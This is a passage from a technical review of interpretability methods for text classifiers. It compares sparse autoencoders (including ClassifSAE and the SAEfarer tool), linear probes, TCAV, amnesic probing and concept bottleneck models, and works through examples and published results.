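| One feature, reduced | (0, 0, 4.5) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favors the sparser description, but the loss is lowest at a score of 4.5, which is too small. When a single feature is active, the best score is the true one minus λ/2. A comparison with a true strength of 0.4 would get a score of zero.

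Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, a function that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

u = TopK(E(a − b))

Suppose each row of E equals the direction of its feature. The encoder then computes 3, 4 and 5 for the three features. The first two are active because their directions, w₁ and w₂, overlap with w₃. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). With k = 2, it also keeps the 4, and the reconstruction overshoots to (3, 8), so training would have to find different weights. The researcher sets the sparsity directly through k instead of adjusting λ until it looks right, but k is the same for a text that expresses one concept and a text that expresses twenty. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed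 activations better than ReLU with an L1 penalty, and that the difference grew with the number of features.

Both versions can produce dead features, which no longer activate on any input. An inactive feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and tends to stay inactive. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died.

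They reduced the number of dead features in two ways. They started training with the encoder's rows equal to the decoder's directions, as in the example, and they added an auxiliary loss. This loss measures how well a few of the dead features can rebuild the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, so that training adjusts those features again. In their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4's activations, only 7% of the 16 million features were dead. Bricken and colleagues had instead reset dead features from time to time, aiming them at activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a similar loss for features that are underused but not yet dead.

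Adding features to an SAE does not always improve the explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the activation space densely with directions. Almost every activation would then have its own feature, so the features would reveal no structure. Real SAEs don't go that far, but the risk grows as the number of features approaches the number of training examples, and a classifier's dataset may contain only a few thousand texts.

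### Words or whole texts, and whose data

Anyone who trains an SAE on a classifier has to choose which activations to use, and Kerrigan and colleagues chose those of individual tokens. Articles in AG News, the news dataset in their example, average 38 words, so a dataset of 120,000 articles yields millions of activations. A reader can also see which word in a story activated a token feature.

The drawback is that the label can be hard to explain. With 8 active features per token, a 38-word article can activate around 300 different features, far too many for a reader to go through. Some of these features may also have no effect on the label. A BERT classifier's head receives only the CLS vector, so removing a feature from any other token after the last layer can't change the label, however well the feature matches the topic. Removing it at an earlier layer can, because attention still carries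 information from that token to CLS.

Le Bail and colleagues avoid both problems by training on whole-text activations. Each text has one vector and ten active features, and in a model like BERT everything that reaches the head passes through that vector. But they lose the location of each feature and have to estimate afterwards which words activated it. They also have far less data, with between 12,000 and 120,000 training texts in each of their four datasets, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. Le Bail and colleagues reuse each text between about 80 and 830 times to reach 10 million training examples. Their SAE for Pythia-1B has 4,096 features, so on the smallest dataset an average feature would be active on only about 29 of the 12,000 tweets. In practice, they observed that repeated passes over a small dataset cause some features to activate on a large share of the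 texts, which makes those features hard to tie to a specific concept.

Other researchers apply SAEs to embeddings, which are whole-text vectors from a separate model. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a TopK SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how Movva and colleagues compute SAE features from each document's embedding, select the features that best predict a label, and have a language model describe the texts that activate each one. Running this procedure on a classifier's labels could show which concepts are associated with the label "business". But the features would come from the embedding model, so they couldn't show whether or how the classifier represents those concepts.

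The other choice is whether to train the SAE on general text or on the task's own data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) analyzes texts with an SAE already trained on an outside corpus. This avoids training a new SAE, and the corpus can be far larger than any classification dataset. The features are also fixed before anyone looks at the task's texts, so a statistical test on those texts doesn't reuse the data that produced the features.

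However, a general SAE is trained on one layer of one model. Fine-tuning the model to classify changes its activations, and an SAE trained before the fine-tuning may reconstruct them poorly. Prompting a model for labels doesn't change its weights, so an existing SAE is more likely to work, although the prompts may differ from the text it was trained on. Most of the SAE's features will also be irrelevant to the task, so someone has to search for the few that are relevant.

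Le Bail and colleagues train a new SAE on the classification dataset, so it learns from the fine-tuned model's activations and from texts on the relevant subject. However, it can't learn concepts that the dataset lacks. For example, an SAE trained on old news stories may have no feature for a topic that first appears after deployment, even if the classifier reacts to it.

### ClassifSAE and the model's own labels

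Even an SAE trained on the right texts has more features than most classification tasks need. Le Bail and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method, ClassifSAE, concentrates the relevant concepts in a small subset of the features. In their experiments they look for 20 concepts, the number that advocates of NMF recommend.

ClassifSAE starts as a TopK SAE with k = 10 and twice as many features as the activation has dimensions. Le Bail and colleagues add a linear classifier that receives only the scores in the chosen subset. They train it together with the SAE to reproduce the labels that the original model predicted, including the wrong ones. The remaining features are free to reconstruct whatever the labels don't depend on. After training, the researchers set those features to zero and keep the subset as the explanation. The full loss is

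0.01 × reconstruction loss + 1 × classification loss + 0.01 × activation-rate penalty

The reconstruction loss is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the batch's average activation, plus an auxiliary term that discourages dead features. The classification loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the added classifier assigns a high probability to the model's label.

The activation-rate penalty deals with features that activate on too many texts. A setting γ fixes the largest share of a batch on which a feature may activate without penalty. The strongest activations up to that limit are exempt, and the penalty is the sum of the rest. If the limit is one activation per batch and a feature activates at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. An L1 penalty with a weight of 1 would include all three and come to 2.8, so it would also shrink the activation of 2.0,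 which is probably the clearest example of the concept. Le Bail and colleagues considered setting the excess activations to zero but chose a penalty because a batch may happen to contain many articles on one topic. A feature for that topic should then be able to exceed the limit, though with a penalty.

They use γ = 0.1 and batches of 500, so each feature can fire on 50 texts per batch without penalty. About 125 articles in a typical AG News batch carry the "Sports" label, and a feature that fired on all of them would exceed the limit by 75. The penalty therefore pushes training to divide sports among several features. With the penalty, an average feature in the subset fires on 8% to 10% of texts, compared with 18% to 45% in the ordinary SAE, and a typical text activates about two of the twenty features. But the limit also penalizes features for concepts that are common. Far more than a tenth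 of film reviews presumably praise the acting, and the penalty would push training to weaken or split a single feature for that praise, even if the classifier treats it as one concept.

Training on the model's labels builds a second classifier, whether or not it also finds the model's concepts, because the encoder and the added linear layer together turn activations into labels. Le Bail and colleagues call the result a proxy for the model's behavior. Their method is fast because it doesn't load any part of the original model during training. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on AG News, training took 14 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for HI-Concept, which repeatedly runs the model's later layers.

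The risk is that the two classifiers reach the same labels using different information. Suppose that stories about diplomacy usually come from the news agency AFP, and that the activation contains both the topic and the agency's name, but the later layers of the model use only the topic. The added classifier could reproduce the "World" labels almost as well from the agency's name. Its feature would then represent something that the activation contains but the model doesn't use.

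Le Bail and colleagues can detect this because they evaluate the features without the added classifier, testing completeness and causal influence on the model's own later layers. A direction that those layers ignore would fail the test of causal influence. With the subset alone, about 96% or more of the labels stay the same on average.

A feature could pass both tests and still explain little. Neither the classification loss nor the activation-rate penalty involves the decoder, so only the reconstruction loss shapes the decoder's directions. If a feature's scores only encode "Sports", the direction that reconstructs best will be close to the average difference between sports articles and other articles. Removing that direction would change many predicted labels, but the feature would explain only that the model predicted "Sports" because the article looked like a sports article.

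The classification loss does little to prevent this, because a feature that merges basketball with football predicts "Sports" as well as two separate features would. Bricken and colleagues describe a related problem in networks that predict the next word. With one on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, each followed by a different word, the average cross-entropy is about 0.82 if the neuron responds to one concept and about 0.69 if it responds to two. Training therefore favors the mixture. They note that the squared error used to train SAEs avoids this problem, but ClassifSAE brings cross-entropy back, with a hundred times the weight of the reconstruction loss. The limit on activation rates discourages merging, but two rare concepts can still share a feature without exceeding it.

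The examples that Le Bail and colleagues publish suggest that a single label can have several distinct features. Those for technology news include one for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam. Another example is an article about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball, which Pythia-1B had labeled "World" instead of "Sports". Three features in the subset were active. Two were linked to sports, and the third, linked to world news, responded strongly to the agency tag "(AFP) AFP". Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this third feature led to the error. This diagnosis is plausible and useful, and a person with a list of expected topics might never have thought to look for an agency tag. But the analysis of that article shows which words activated the feature without testing whether the feature changed the label. Removing the feature from the activation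 and checking whether the model then answers "Sports" would test this.

### SAEfarer and the search through thousands of features

Some advocates want to keep the long list of features that an SAE produces. *Position* argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and concedes that simpler methods do better when the concept is already known. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates, and the researcher keeps those that meet some criterion. This works only if the candidates are precise. *Position* mentions a language model in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote a line of verse ending in that word, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. A feature for animals in general would have been much weaker evidence.

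*Position* adds that an unreliable feature does limited harm in this kind of search. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the relationship holds without the SAE. For a classifier, this would confirm that the concept correlates with a label, but not that the model relies on the concept, because another property of the same texts could be responsible.

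SAEfarer, a tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, supports such a search. The SAE for the AG News model has 6,144 features, too many for a user to inspect, so the tool ranks them using confusion matrices. Each feature's matrix counts the articles that activate it by predicted and true label. If a user selects "Business" as the prediction and "Sci/Tech" as the true label, the tool ranks features by the share of their activating articles on which the model made that mistake. The user can also rank features by all errors, or by how often the model predicts "Sports" regardless of the true label.

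Selecting a feature opens a page with the passages that activate it most, its confusion matrix, and a chart of the model's predicted probabilities at each level of activation. One feature responds to sports statistics, and the model gives "Sports" a high probability whenever this feature is active. Others respond to hostages, to Nintendo consoles, and to emotions about finance and the economy. These features are much narrower than the "middling movie" and "boring movie" that Jourdan and colleagues found with NMF, as advocates of long feature lists hope. But the two lists come from different tasks and different layers, so the number of features isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

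Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about SAEs. Each joined a two-hour video call with a tutorial, some practice and 30 minutes to explore the AG News model. The students liked the tool overall and found the rankings helpful. They gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". The pilot can't show whether they came away with correct beliefs about the classifier, because they explored freely and there was no answer key to check their findings against.

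Some of them doubted the features themselves, because they found some with no clear meaning and others whose behavior they couldn't reproduce with their own test sentences. One student called SAEfarer a nice tool but expected that it "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues agree that the SAE could be better. They propose trying other sizes and sparsity levels, using newer architectures, and ignoring padding tokens, which are filler added to make texts the same length.

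Weak activations are also a problem. One feature's strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle, but it also activates weakly on the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. The ranking counts an article if any token activates the feature at all, so this text counts as much in the confusion matrix as a report on a shuttle launch. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest giving strong activations more weight.

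With thousands of features, some will also rank highly by luck. Suppose the model mislabels 6% of articles and each of the 6,144 features is active on ten articles picked at random. More than 100 features would then have an error rate of at least 30%, although none is related to the errors. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, so users can be wary of rare ones. Ranking the features again on a second set of articles would show which ones still rank highly.

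Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can keep its high rank on new articles without causing the errors. Suppose the console feature is active on 20 articles, and the model labels 8 of them "Business" when the dataset labels them "Sci/Tech". Those eight articles might report how many consoles a company sold, and a different feature, for sales figures, might move the model toward "Business". Removing the console feature would then leave all eight labels unchanged. The model's labels may also be right and the dataset's wrong. Some of the students suspected this when they looked at features with high error rates, but SAEfarer displayed only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't read the full article to check.

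## The case for linear probes

Suppose a user of SAEfarer suspects that sales figures lead the news classifier to answer "Business". An advocate of linear probes would label a few hundred articles by whether they contain sales figures, fit a direction to the labels and measure its error rate on other labeled articles. The user would then have a direction for sales figures with a known error rate, without searching for a matching component.

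Linear probes can work with few labeled examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, needed only 30 pictures per concept to show that an image classifier associates dumbbells with arms. They also found that probes for colors were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people improved in later layers, which gives a rough idea of where the network computes each concept.

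### Fitting a direction

A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability p that a text with activation a expresses the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·a + b))

Training adjusts the direction v and the offset b to maximize the probability of the researcher's labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe predicts that the concept is present when p is above one half.

A difference-of-means probe needs no training. Its direction is the one that Shafran and colleagues compared with semi-NMF for steering:

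v = (average activation of texts with the concept) − (average activation of texts without it)

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the boundary halfway between the two groups' average scores on v.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a researcher has labeled four film reviews for praise of the acting.

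| Review | Praises the acting | Activation | Score on (2, 0), difference of means | Score on (1, −1), logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | (6, 4) | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | No | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No | (4, 4) | 8 | 0 |

The group averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0) and its boundary lies at 6. That boundary misclassifies reviews 1 and 4. Logistic regression with little or no penalty finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the groups perfectly. For example, both neurons might respond to review length, and subtracting one from the other cancels that effect.

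The more accurate direction does not necessarily describe the concept better. The second neuron has the same average in both groups, so its weight of −1 only corrects for length. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports the same problem. Its experiments made the setup as favorable as possible to learning the concept alone, but the trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

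The error rate also depends on which texts the researcher chooses as counterexamples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a probe for politicians. The probe may detect anything political if the counterexamples are other people's names, or any person's name if they are random words. Either probe could have a low error rate on its own test set without detecting politicians specifically.

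### Does the classifier respond to the direction?

Kim and colleagues test whether v matters to the classifier with a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". They nudge a text's activation a short way along v and ask whether the raw score of class c rises. With g_c as the part of the classifier that turns an activation into that score, the slope is

S(x) = ∇g_c(a)·v

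The TCAV score is the share of texts in the class for which S(x) is positive. Because even a random set of examples produces some direction, Kim and colleagues refit the vector with different random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and check whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

If only a linear head follows the cut, S(x) is the same for every text, so each vector's TCAV score is either 0 or 1. Any flaw in the direction also affects the score. Suppose the classifier's positive logit for the four reviews is 3 − a₂. It labels reviews 1 and 3 positive and reviews 2 and 4 negative, so praise of the acting makes no difference. The difference of means correctly gives a slope of 0. The logistic direction gives a slope of 1 for every review, and so a TCAV score of 1, because its correction for length happens to point toward "positive". Refitting it with new random counterexamples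 wouldn't help if they had the same relation to length.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behavior they could partly verify. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They measured how far each network relied on the picture itself by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a caption and a picture are much easier to separate than two concepts in a review.

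In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) asked why text classifiers trained on general abuse miss much of the anti-Asian abuse that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity, from implicit abuse, such as a tweet that calls the disease "wuhanvirus". All the classifiers were versions of RoBERTa. The F1 scores below are for EA, a test set in which most of the abuse is implicit.

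| Training data | F1 on EA | TCAV, explicit abuse | TCAV, implicit abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki (general) | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Founta (general) | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| CH (COVID-related, mostly explicit) | 0.62 | not measured | 0.35 |
| EA (COVID-related, mostly implicit) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The general classifiers respond to explicit abuse but not to implicit abuse, which would explain their low F1. The CH classifier fits this explanation less well, because it reaches an F1 of 0.62 on tweets that are mostly implicit abuse, even though its score of 0.35 doesn't count as significant sensitivity to implicit abuse.

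The vectors behind these scores are averages of the activations of a few concept examples, not trained probes. The researchers tried training linear classifiers to find the vectors, but the results varied so much with the choice of random counterexamples that they could not reproduce them. They did not subtract an average for other tweets, so the vectors also contain whatever tweets have in common. That may be why even a set of random tweets scored 0.00 rather than about 0.5. A score of zero means that moving toward those tweets almost never raises the abuse score, possibly because doing so lowers it.

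TCAV also counts a tiny positive slope the same as a large one. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) add a second measure, the sum of the positive slopes divided by the number of texts. They wanted to test whether abuse classifiers treat negative words about a minority group as sufficient proof of abuse. As a check, they used 140 hateful sentences and 140 that object to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." They averaged each classifier's accuracy over all possible decision thresholds and subtracted the average from one. A classifier that ignored the difference between the two kinds of sentence would score 0.50. One trained on the TweetEval dataset scored 0.50, and two others scored 0.40 and 0.41. They report that their TCAV measures lead to similar conclusions without requiring such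 a test set.

### Reading the activations or learning the task

A probe is itself a trained model, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than how the network represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by probing the language model ELMo for 45 part-of-speech tags, which mark a word as a noun, an adjective and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

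| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Advocates of linear probes cite this result as a reason to keep probes simple. But even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, so linearity alone doesn't rule out memorization. Simple probes can also miss information. When Hewitt and Liang probed for which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% and the nearest equivalent of a linear probe reached 89.0%. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites similar findings and warns that information isn't necessarily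 absent when a linear probe fails to find it.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had an accuracy of 96.6% and a selectivity of 31.4, making it slightly less accurate but more selective than on the first layer. They suggest that this is because the first layer makes it easier to recognize individual words. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a language model steered by a prompt, predicted 74.5% of the random tags. The paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible, since the activations may help it too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations. A probe scores worse on this measure if it needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

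Random tags can't be applied to whole texts in quite the same way. A word occurs many times, so a probe that has memorized its tag will also tag it correctly in new sentences. Most reviews occur only once, so if each had its own random label, no probe could beat guessing on new reviews, and every probe would look selective. The control labels need to depend on something that recurs, such as the film under review.

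*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control in this way. Its probes predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning helps the model solve a task. Early activations help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and the real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

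For text classifiers, comparing probes with classifiers that see only the text is at least as useful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four language models to recognize harmful prompts. On XSTest, a dataset in which harmless prompts also contain alarming words, the probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The activations therefore contained useful information that simple word counts did not. On prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. An error rate measured on one dataset may therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate on another. *How Do Linear Probes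 Emerge?* (2026) found that two features in a model's first layer carry most of a toxicity probe's signal, which suggests that this probe also depends heavily on particular words.

### Present but unused

A selective probe shows that the activations contain the concept, but the classifier may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the model's output changes.

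Removing the direction v replaces each activation a with

a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

Removing one direction rarely eliminates all the information a probe can use. Taking (1, −1) out of the activations for the four film reviews leaves (1, 1), (5, 5), (0, 0) and (4, 4), and a new probe along (1, 1) can still label three of the four correctly. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly train a probe and remove its direction until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, the second removal would reduce every activation to zero and destroy everything else the layer contained. To account for such damage, Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions and compare the effects.

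They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which had to predict the word at each position. Before they removed anything, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
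| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase from BERT's activations far better than chance, yet removing that information does not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information does much more damage than removing random dimensions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct tags back and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, so the damage probably came from losing the tags. The result for grammatical relations is less convincing because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive.

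Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal across six properties, although six is too few to establish much. The finding about phrases also depends on the setup, because the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about where phrases start lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random removal. They intervened at the last layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

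Advocates accept that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept, but they point out that the probe supplies a direction for testing this. A researcher could remove the directions for sales figures from a text classifier's summarizing vector and count how many "Business" labels change, compared with removing random directions. If removing a single direction changes few labels, the classifier may still use the concept, because, as *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) argues, the concept may survive in other directions. If many labels change, the cause may be that the removed directions also carry correlated concepts, such as mentions of companies.

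### Probing for a few neurons

An ordinary probe spreads its weights over every neuron in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues limit a probe to k neurons, which leaves it less capacity to memorize and shows where in the layer a concept is represented. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so they start with the neurons whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. They retrain the probe repeatedly, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights. They searched for over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

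With k = 1, the probes found neurons that respond almost exclusively to French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%, so a neuron that detects a concept well may still contribute little to the model's predictions.

Sparse probes connect supervised probing to decomposition because they test the superposition hypothesis on named concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that seemed to respond specifically to phrases such as "social security", but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from almost everything else. Their sum is the kind of direction that decomposition methods are designed to find without labels.

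The evidence is often ambiguous, though. If one neuron detects athletes poorly and several together detect them well, the model may store the concept in superposition, or it may have a separate neuron for each sport. A good score can also be misleading when a concept is rare. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on the probing dataset, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations on ordinary text. Most of the rest were on section headings, and the dataset's counterexamples included few of those.

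### Routing the decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each named concept, then computes the label from those scores alone with a linear formula. Changing the classifier in this way avoids the question of whether it uses a concept. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, which converts an existing text classifier into such a model.

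A language model reads the texts and names their topics, and a clustering step merges similar topics into candidate concepts. Bhan and colleagues compute a difference-of-means direction for each candidate. They then rank the candidates by how much each one matters to the original classifier's predictions and how accurately its direction detects it. They add high-ranking concepts to the bottleneck in rounds, each time comparing the model with a version that has an extra, unnamed path from the activations to the label. Once the model without that path performs at least 95% as well, they stop adding concepts and discard the path.

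On AG News, the BERT classifier converted by CT-CBM used 12 concepts and was 90.6% accurate, against 91.0% for the original. C3M, an earlier bottleneck method, used 41 concepts and reached 90.1%. CT-CBM also detected its concepts more accurately, with an F1 of 74.5 against 68.8, but some of that lead comes from selecting concepts partly for being easy to detect. The conversion reduced accuracy more on a dataset of medical abstracts, from 62.7% to 56.7%, about the same loss as with the competing methods.

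Those results used concept labels that a language model had assigned with C3M's procedure, which checks each text for each concept. With CT-CBM's own labels, which take less computation to produce, the F1 for detecting concepts on AG News fell to 52.1, but the classifier was 91.1% accurate. If its predictions depended only on whether the named concepts were present, such poor detection should have lowered its accuracy. The concept scores may have carried other information about the label, a problem known as leakage, or CT-CBM's concept labels may have been unreliable. In either case, a reader can't assume that a score measures only the concept it is named after. The evidence that the scores influence the decision is stronger. With C3M's labels, correcting up to four concept scores per text raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8%.

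Like a probe, a bottleneck can't reveal a concept that is missing from its list. CT-CBM's list doesn't depend on a person thinking of the concepts, but it contains only those a language model identifies in the texts. It could leave out something the classifier responds to, such as a news agency's tag. CT-CBM's unnamed path can show that something is missing, because accuracy rises when the path is included, but it can't show what. An accurate probe for sales figures gives no such warning, because it would be just as accurate if the classifier based its decisions on the tag.

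## Whether sparse features classify text better than a probe

In the largest comparison so far, linear classifiers trained on SAE features, the scores that an SAE computes from a model's activations, had no consistent advantage over classifiers trained on the raw activations. If SAE features match concepts better than neurons do, a classifier that uses them might need fewer labels and make fewer mistakes. To test this on detecting sales figures in news articles, a researcher can label some articles, train both classifiers on most of them and measure accuracy on the rest.

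An SAE probe is a linear classifier like an ordinary probe, but its inputs are feature scores instead of raw activations. A large SAE has more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually keep only k of them. They pick the features whose average scores differ most between texts with and without the concept, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons.

The SAE computes its scores from the activation, so the scores can't contain any information about the text that the activation lacks. *Position* gives this loss of information as a reason for SAE probes to do worse. But the loss limits only how well the best possible classifier can do, and a linear probe may do much worse than that. Suppose a neuron is at 2 or −2 when the concept is present and at 0 when it is absent. No single threshold on the neuron separates the two cases. If one SAE feature is active at 2 and another at −2, a threshold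 on the sum of their scores separates them.

Advocates expected SAE features to help most when labels are scarce. A layer has thousands of neurons, and a linear classifier with more weights than labeled texts can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. A penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. If one SAE feature matched the concept, the probe would need only a weight and a threshold. The same reasoning applies to unbalanced labels, where one class has few examples, and to noisy labels, because a probe with few weights can't easily fit individual mistakes.

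However, choosing the features also takes labels. Suppose an SAE has 131,000 features unrelated to the concept, each active on a random tenth of all texts. Given two labeled texts that express the concept and two that don't, about 1,060 of those features would be active on both texts that express it and on neither of the others. Even if the SAE also had the right feature, four labels wouldn't be enough to identify it.

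### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The easier questions include whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. Harder ones include whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers took activations from the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, and used SAEs from Google's public Gemma Scope collection. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B with similar results.

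They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after PCA
- nearest neighbors, which copies the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 features.

With so many candidates, some method will score well on any given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked what practitioners would gain from adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each dataset, they picked the ordinary method with the highest AUC on validation texts and recorded its AUC on separate test texts. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. They call this the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

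| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing (up to 1,024 training texts) | Slight decrease in AUC |
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced labels | 5% to 95% of texts with the concept | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted texts | Altered test texts for 8 datasets | Worse than logistic regression |

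In the last two conditions, the validation texts are a poor guide to the test texts, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Choosing those probes lowered the average test AUC, so they must have done slightly worse overall on the test data than the methods they replaced. In the harder conditions, SAE probes won on up to 40 datasets. Some of those wins mean little, because with very few labels most methods had a perfect validation score and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE.

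A feature that is accurate on one set of texts can fail on shifted ones. One feature, for the phrase "living room", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. It didn't activate on the French phrase. The researchers also removed features whose descriptions looked irrelevant. On two datasets this raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

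Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that entering several SAE probes in the validation round gave SAE probes more chances to win it by luck. But SAE probes also lost when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary method. They also made some choices that helped the SAEs, such as using test results to decide which SAEs and values of k to keep.

Kantamneni and Engels summarized the work in a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, where a commenter raised another objection. All the tests on a model used the same layer, which the researchers had picked because the ordinary methods did best there, and a concept might have a clear feature at another layer. Someone replied that this favors ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

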